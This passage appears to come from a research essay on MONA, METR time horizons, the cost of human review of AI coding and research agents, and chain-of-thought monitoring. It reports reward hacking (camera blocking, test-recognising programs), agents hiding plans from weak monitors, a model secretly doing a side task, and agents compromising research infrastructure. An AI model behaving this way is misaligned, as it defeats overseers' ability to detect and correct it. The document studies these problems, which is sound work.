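Lindner found research proposals much easier to judge than to invent, so he thought his feedback could train an agent to be a better researcher than he was. He hoped that agents trained this way could automate AI safety research, even if they couldn't match the best systems trained on outcomes.

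Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to miss plans whose benefits people can't see. Their example was Move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which MONA would probably not have learned because experts at first mistook it for a blunder. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was less clear, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He said some openings that Go programs discovered would be harder to approve, since people had to look about ten moves ahead to understand them. He suggested training a Go program on the judgements of a good amateur to find out how far it could surpass that player. Lindner liked the idea but wasn't planning to try it.

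The researchers didn't recommend MONA for current systems. They argued that developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that the possible harm is limited. They advised improving monitoring first, but warned against using a weak monitor's score in ordinary reinforcement learning, because this can teach the agent to hide what it is doing, as in the loan experiment. If developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all, they may already need MONA.

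Shah gave another reason to study MONA early. The first attempt to use it on a real system will probably work badly, because developers won't know how to give good approval. If they wait until reward hacking becomes serious, they will have to learn under pressure.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, agents sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but developers would need a different way to stop such hacks in other tasks. They can make steps smaller so that people can judge each one more easily, but people then have to make more judgements and may find it harder to see where a plan is going.

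### Replacing perfect approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Heath (2026) tried replacing the perfect approval in the camera experiment with approval from a trained model. Heath first checked the data the original team had released for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. This check confirmed the published result but did not involve a new training run.

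| Training method | Pushed in one box as intended | Blocked the camera and cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, original data | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with perfect approval, original data | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with trained approval, Heath's best run | 11.9% | 0% |

For the new runs, Heath trained one simple model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to cheating. An action's approval was the difference between the two predictions. None of the agents trained this way learned to cheat consistently, but they also rarely completed the task.

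The low success rate is a poor measure of how much imperfect approval hurts performance, because Heath's best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. The agent failed to do anything useful in 88 per cent of its attempts, so it had little chance to discover a way to cheat that would increase its reward. With longer training, it might learn the task or learn to exploit the models that supply its approval.

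## What human supervision costs agents that plan for hours or days

Heath's agents pushed boxes around a small grid, whereas the agents companies use in 2026 are language models that write software and run experiments for hours at a time. Their users have to decide how often to stop them and check their work, and for software there are now figures on how much is lost by doing so.

### How long a task an agent can finish alone

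METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, rates agents by the length of task they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take over tasks that an agent completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks as fast as they can. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

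p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than all being about 50%. METR gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

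The horizons have grown quickly and become harder to measure. The 2025 paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a person would need for them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

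*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure for Opus 4.6 is better documented than this second-hand account, though newer models have probably passed it.

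METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people METR times have no background in the project, so they work more like new employees than like the engineers who usually do such jobs. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

Ramez Naam, a commentator on technology, thinks the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in real work is very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used company data to estimate the length of real tasks at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. The comparison mixes different models and ways of judging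 success, so the exact ratio means little, but it suggests that people who use agents for real work have to check much shorter jobs than METR's horizons imply.

### How review limits the gain

Suppose a job takes a person 8 hours and an agent 1 hour, so the agent working alone is 8 times as fast. If a person then spends 2 hours reviewing the result, the job takes 3 hours, which is about 2.7 times as fast. If the person reviews only one job in ten, the average time is 1.2 hours, or about 6.7 times as fast.

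A faster agent doesn't help much if someone reviews every job. An agent that finished in 6 minutes would still need the 2 hours of review, so it would be only 3.8 times as fast as a person, and no agent could be more than 4 times as fast. If someone reviewed only one job in ten, the same agent would be nearly 27 times as fast. As agents get faster, a firm that reviews every job therefore falls further behind firms that review one in ten.

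These sums assume that the agent's work is always right. The next table assumes that review catches every faulty job and that a person then spends 8 hours redoing each one.

| Jobs the agent gets right | Gain if someone reviews every job | Gain if someone reviews one job in ten | Faulty jobs that slip through per 100, with one in ten reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 times | 6.7 times | 0 |
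| 80% | 1.7 times | 5.9 times | 18 |
| 50% | 1.1 times | 5.0 times | 45 |

At a success rate of 50 per cent, full review removes nearly all the gain. But more than half of the 7 hours is spent redoing bad work, and a firm that skips the review still has the bad work without knowing which jobs are faulty. This may not matter much for a draft that a customer will test anyway, but faulty changes to a payment system could cost far more than the time saved is worth.

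Asking for approval during a job also means waiting. Suppose an agent with an hour of work stops six times for approval of the next stage of its plan. The overseer takes half an hour to notice each request and 5 minutes to read the stage. The job now takes 4.5 hours, although she has worked for only 30 minutes. She can make up for most of this delay by running several agents and reading one plan while the others work, but the number of jobs is then limited by the time she has to review them. If each job takes her 2 hours to review, she can get through four in an eight-hour day, however many agents she has.

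### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that reached this limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, and the company measured that output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can inspect before they accept (merge) it.

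The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Because developers started at different times, the researchers could partly separate the tools' effect from things that affected the whole company.

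Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers' main estimate of the tools' contribution is lower, a factor of about 1.5. A developer's output jumped by about 12 per cent when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. Developers chose when to start, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
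|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median proposed change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Reviewers coped largely by approving more pull requests without comment.

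He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If these measures are right, much of the earlier human review did little to catch faults that show up quickly. But the measures wouldn't reveal a poor design that makes the software hard to change a year later, the kind of long-range mistake that matters most in planning.

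Human review also slowed the AI-written changes it covered. They took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after the researchers adjusted for the size of the changes. This could be partly because developers gave AI harder jobs.

Researchers could directly measure how much human supervision reduces an agent's capability by giving one model the same jobs twice, once with a person approving its plan and once without. The data from He and colleagues can't substitute for such a trial, because the company changed its review practices while its developers were still learning to use the tools.

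*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that people merge agents' changes faster, on average, than human-written changes, although four of the five agents drew more comments. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the delay that He and colleagues found, since people may give agents simpler jobs. A quick merge can also mean that nobody checked the change. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most of the open-source pull requests that people produced with AI closed without explicit review. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the outcome depended mostly on who submitted the change, whether or not an agent wrote it. A merge rate may therefore reflect the submitter more than the agent's plan.

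*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis controlled for who had contributed them. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, though only to about 40 per cent in projects that stayed active throughout. These people already skipped more reviews at the start, so some of the difference comes from who chooses to run a fleet, but review did become less common as they automated more.

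### What people still add to AI research

Research is a harder test of planning than routine software development because someone has to choose a question and decide which results to believe. It may take weeks to find out whether the choice was good.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that when the company's own researchers used agents, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and nobody outside the company has verified the paper's figures. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities, chose which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

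The agents soon did better alone. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often they completed tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures imply a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on the company's own research tasks, far short of a working week. The success rate also varied by task, from 79 per cent for monitoring a training run to 35 per cent for launching one and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so some of the improvement may not come from the models.

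An agent can also hand in work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that such work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Even so, in a survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep agents for three months.

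The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A reviewer paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day, half as much. For a company that uses agents this heavily, the time review takes is a bigger drawback than the reviewer's wages.

The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage had developed solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

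Outside tests had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been hard on approaches unlike their own.

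METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has the quick automatic check that makes outcome reward work so well in mathematics.

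From August to October 2026, METR also examined how Anthropic uses its own models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff said research advanced mainly with AI assistance and less through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

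In informal votes, some Anthropic employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't mean the whole company speeds up as much. If agents make coding 12 times as fast but coding was half the work, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)). The other half may well include the decisions that people still make.

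In 2026, agents in these laboratories therefore do much of the engineering, while people decide what is worth trying, largely because people are still better at that. Human direction does not reduce capability there, since the research would go worse without it. This differs from the division of planning that Kosoy and Shah discussed, because neither of them wanted people to do the hard part.

People's advantage over AI in judging ideas may not last. One OpenAI researcher told the company that their own judgement was still better but that they weren't at all sure this would continue for long. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. If it works as well as OpenAI hopes, insisting on human direction will start to slow research down.

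### Reading the agent's reasoning

A person has to read a plan to approve it, but an agent that works for hours produces far more text than she has time to read. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to change a test so that a faulty program passes. The monitor may catch the plan while the agent's actions still look ordinary.

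OpenAI's main protection against failures of its planned automated researcher is monitoring by other language models, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, an online summary of an interview with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a progress report, METR (2026) described an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions and had to detect when it was secretly working on a second task. The detection rate depended on the relative strength of the two models. To keep the same protection, a developer may therefore have to buy a better monitor whenever the agent improves.

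The cost of running a monitor is fairly predictable. A monitor that costs a tenth as much as the agent adds about 10 per cent to the bill, and one that costs as much as the agent doubles it. But a person still has to deal with the alarms. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, the 10 false alarms take half an hour at 3 minutes each. According to iXBT, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers ran at least 16 agents at once in October. At the same rate, 16 agents would produce 160 false alarms a day, which would take eight hours to deal with.

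Monitoring may also limit how developers can train their models. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to hide its plans, as the agent did in MONA's loan experiment. If they reward only results, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. Models might also reason more efficiently in a form that people can't follow, and a developer who required readable text would then give up that efficiency. The loss could be close to zero if ordinary language turns out to be a good medium for planning.

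OpenAI acknowledged in September that more capable systems "can become harder to monitor". If so, monitoring, the way to supervise long plans that takes the least human time, will become less reliable as agents take on longer ones. People would have to go back to reviewing more of the work themselves and would lose the time that monitoring was supposed to save.

### The cost of leaving agents alone

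Autonomy can also delay developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns later forced the company to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pause didn't stop all research, but a team that did lose two weeks in a year could have spent the same time, nearly 4 per cent of the year, on extra supervision.
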